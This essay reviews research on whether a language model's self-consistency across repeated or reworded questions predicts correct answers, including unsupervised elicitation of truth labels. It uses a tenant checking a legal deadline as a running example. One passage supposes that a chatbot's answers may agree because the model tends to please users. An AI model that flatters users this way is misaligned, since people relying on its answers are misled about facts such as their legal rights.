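If right answers were equally consistent in all four collections, passing the consistency check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.9 on the easiest collection and only 1.1 on FinQA. The FinQA result is surprising because agreement should be stronger evidence on open questions, as in the example of the lockers. But a model that reads the wrong row of a table may do so every time and repeat the same wrong answer. The tenant's deadline is also an open question with a numerical answer, and nobody has measured how often models repeat their mistakes about housing law.

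### Harder questions and longer tasks

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement can be worth even less. In a graduate course, 53 participants put science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. On the science questions, which have four options, GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Of those favourite answers, 48% were wrong. The model was right 48% of the time overall, so high agreement raised its accuracy by only four points. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often. (GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason before answering, so current models may behave differently.)

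Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Repeating a question with the options in the same order can't reveal this effect. If the tenant offers a chatbot "14, 21 or 30 days", she should change the order when she asks again. She also needn't ask many times. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the answers had reached a consensus cut the number of repeats by 60% without raising the error rate.

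*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps. Each model attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. In each run, the agent searched for documents, read some of them and gave an answer. When an agent used at most two different sequences of steps across its ten runs at a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time.

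Difficulty explains part of this gap, because agents are both less consistent and more likely to fail on hard questions. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and success vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and became weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, though it stayed fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro. On the hardest questions, consistent agents did better than inconsistent ones for all four models under a more lenient score. The original score made them appear worse for three of the four, largely because it rejected right answers in slightly different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Such answers made up about 30% of the consistent agents' "errors" on these questions.

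For both studies, the likelihood ratio of agreement is again the odds of a right answer when the model agreed with itself, divided by the overall odds of a right answer. The figures for Ding are for the science questions.

| Study and model | What had to agree | Right overall | Right when it agreed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, both models | Four versions of a question | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
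| Ding, GPT-4.1 | 40 of 50 repeats | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini | 40 of 50 repeats | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 40 of 50 repeats | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Ding, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 10 repeats | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Ding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 10 repeats | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Mehta, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 3 runs | 72% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Mehta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 runs | 82% | 88% | 1.6 |
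| Mehta, GPT-5 | 3 of 3 runs | 80% | 88% | 1.9 |
| Mehta, Llama 3.1 70B | 3 of 3 runs | 74% | 87% | 2.4 |

Agreement raised the odds of a correct answer in every row, but by at most a factor of 2.4, which would raise the tenant's probability from 50% to 71%. The rows for Opus and Sonnet 4.6 are based on only 48 questions each, so the difference between them is uncertain.

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than its smaller version did, and Opus more often than Sonnet. In both pairs, agreement was a weaker sign of a correct answer in the more consistent model. Mehta found something similar. Of the four agents, Claude was the most consistent and Llama the least, and 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. A model that nearly always repeats itself will also repeat many of its mistakes, so a model's reputation for consistency shouldn't give the tenant extra confidence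 in a record without contradictions.

These gains are modest, but asking a model how sure it is seems to work less well. Mehta compared how well the two methods predicted failure on 100 questions, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and their consistency between 0.65 and 0.74.

### Errors that stay put

A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that a model repeats across rewordings or repeated attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models make fewer of them. They gave trivia and science questions to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When a model got a question wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and counted a consistent error if all 15 meant the same as the first.

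Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So repeating a question exposes a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. These models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

Measuring the variation in a model's answers separated right answers from inconsistent errors very well, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On consistent errors it scored only 0.36 to 0.54, but a low score was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected errors that didn't vary. Other methods also did poorly on these errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75.

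A misleading question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer on every attempt. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Each model attempted every version five times. The red herrings lowered the share of right answers from 59% to 46%, but the answers remained about as stable, so checking their stability would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

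The average combines different results for different types of model. With a red herring, models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, while the five models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode repeat one diverted answer, while reasoning models' answers vary. The difference is statistically clear but small, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score covers right answers as well as wrong ones. Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others, so choosing a reasoning model gives the tenant little protection.

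Suppose her message mentions that her landlord is about to sell the building. If this leads the model to the wrong rule, every fresh copy that reads the message may make the same mistake. She can't easily tell which details are irrelevant, but she can ask the model what decides the length of the period, then give one fresh copy only those facts and another the whole message. If their answers differ, one of the extra details may be misleading the model.

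### Models that always give the same answer

A buyer may want to know whether more consistent models are more accurate, which is a different question from whether a given model is right more often when its answers are consistent. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions.

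Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 (where 1 is a perfect match). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. The paper doesn't fully explain this, but its accuracy figures suggest a reason. Six of the weakest models have almost the same scores as one another on all six question collections, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models that always picked the same option number would score this way. They would also be perfectly consistent, because the paraphrases left the options in their original order.

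### Finding true labels without an answer key

The studies discussed so far used consistency as a sign of whether answers a model had already given were right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used consistency to choose the answers, with much better results.

Their method takes a large set of statements and looks for the best way to label each one true or false, without any help from people. It gives every complete set of labels a score,

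U = αP − I.

P measures *mutual predictability*. The method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the statements and the other labels, and records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these log probabilities. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

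The paper illustrates the two parts with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. If opposite statements must get opposite labels, four ways remain, including one that favours lying and cheating. All four are logically consistent, so predictability is needed to pick out the sensible labels. A model given "true" next to the statement favouring honesty will predict "true" for the one favouring correct code, and it gives this pair a higher probability than the pair favouring lying and cheating.

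Thousands of statements have too many possible combinations of labels to try them all. The method starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, repairing any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

The researchers then trained models on the resulting labels and tested them on new questions. Accuracy on common misconceptions was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. Accuracy on checking solutions to math problems was 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. On judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, models trained on the method's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment with the correct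 labels removed from the file, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

These results are partial evidence against the old objection that a false story can be as coherent as a true one. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search replaced them as it ran. For these models and subjects, the most coherent set of labels was mostly the true one.

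Logic contributed less to the results than predictability, the model's measure of which statements belong together. Removing the penalty for contradictions made results on common misconceptions only moderately worse. The penalty was essential on helpfulness and harmlessness, because without it the method almost always settled on the trivial solution of giving every statement the same label. Logic's smaller contribution may explain why the solver that Salla and colleagues tested, which enforced logic alone, raised consistency far more than accuracy.

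The method also depends on what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of search succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that produced the data well. Wen and colleagues tested their method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance, because the model had not learned to associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

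The tenant can't use the method because she has 40 entries instead of thousands, and because most chatbots don't show the probabilities they assign to words. But the result suggests that a model's answers taken together can contain more truth than any single reply, if the model has learned the subject well. She can't assume it has learned a rule well when that rule appears mostly in local statutes.

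### Consistent about something else

An earlier method shows why logical consistency alone isn't enough. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. The method presents each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and searches for a pattern in the activity that gives each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and neither should be close to one half. True beliefs should fit this pattern because exactly one of the two answers is right.

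Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features also have this property. For example, a pattern could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when a question mentions furniture, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and show complete certainty, although the pattern has nothing to do with truth. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent, such as whether a character described in the text agreed with a statement.

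Wen and colleagues knew of this problem and introduced mutual predictability to deal with it. But labels can also be mutually predictable because they follow a pattern other than truth. For example, if every statement labelled "true" favours tenants, the model can predict the next label without considering the law.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often methods without answer keys go wrong in this way. One dataset paired right and wrong solutions to mathematical problems. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution from each pair, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two, so features that were more prominent to the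 model did more damage.

Political statements were harder still. When the task was to identify factually correct statements, almost every method produced labels that matched the speakers' political leaning better than they matched the facts. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that takes less compute, not the 2025 method itself. In it, a model labels examples repeatedly, using each round's labels as a guide for the next. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as the 2025 method's. They also used fairly small models for most of the tests, so the 2025 method might do better with a stronger one. Still, the 2025 method's accurate labels came from collections where truth was probably the most prominent pattern, and someone without an answer key can't tell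 whether that is true of her own collection.

In a conversation with a chatbot, the most prominent pattern may well be that the answers match what the user wants to hear. The tenant can look for this by checking whom each answer in her record favours. If nearly all of them favour her, they may agree with one another because the model tends to please users. She can then ask the same questions in a new conversation as if she were the landlord. Any answer that changes is suspect, because the law is the same whoever asks.

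### What a second model adds

If one model's consistency is weak evidence that its answer is right, the tenant might ask another company's model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models consistently make the same errors, and measurements of this conflict.

Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Adding the second model's internal activity to a detector trained on the first made consistent errors easier to find in every comparison. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) reports that agreement between models interpreting cancer guidelines also improved predictions of which answers were right.

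Zhang and colleagues found much more overlap. In 4,264 cases that both of their models had faced, both made consistent errors in 159. They had expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. (The 45 seems to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, of which there were 282, so the comparison probably understates the overlap.)

Hard questions cause some of the overlap, because both models get them wrong even if the models have nothing else in common. It matters more to the tenant whether two models that are both wrong also give the same wrong answer. Ding checked this on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five expected by chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was six out of 12, which could still be chance. All four models in the comparison missed six of the questions,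 and on one of these they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and their second model was much larger than the first. They also counted an overlap only if every sampled answer from both models matched. Newer models may share more training data, but none of these studies tests that.

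A rough calculation shows how much the overlap between the models' errors matters. If both models in the finance study made consistent errors in a little over 5% of the 4,264 cases, each made about 225, and roughly 70% of those were shared with the other model. Suppose the tenant is 61% confident after one model answers consistently, and a second model confirms a right answer 90% of the time (an invented figure).

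| Share of consistent errors that the second model repeats | Her confidence if it agrees | Her confidence if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 34% |
| 10% | 93% | 15% |

The second model's agreement raises the chance that the answer is right by about five points with the larger overlap, and makes the answer nearly certain with the smaller one. The tenant doesn't know which overlap applies to questions about deposits, so she should treat agreement between two chatbots as weak support.

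Disagreement is useful in both rows. In Zhang and colleagues' data, asking a second model would expose about three in ten of the errors that the first one repeats, and more if some of the shared errors were different wrong answers to the same question. Their conclusion that asking several models doesn't detect consistent errors therefore goes too far. Asking the first model again, however many times, would reveal none of these errors. So after two or three identical answers from one chatbot, the tenant should ask a different one the open question, without mentioning the 14 days.
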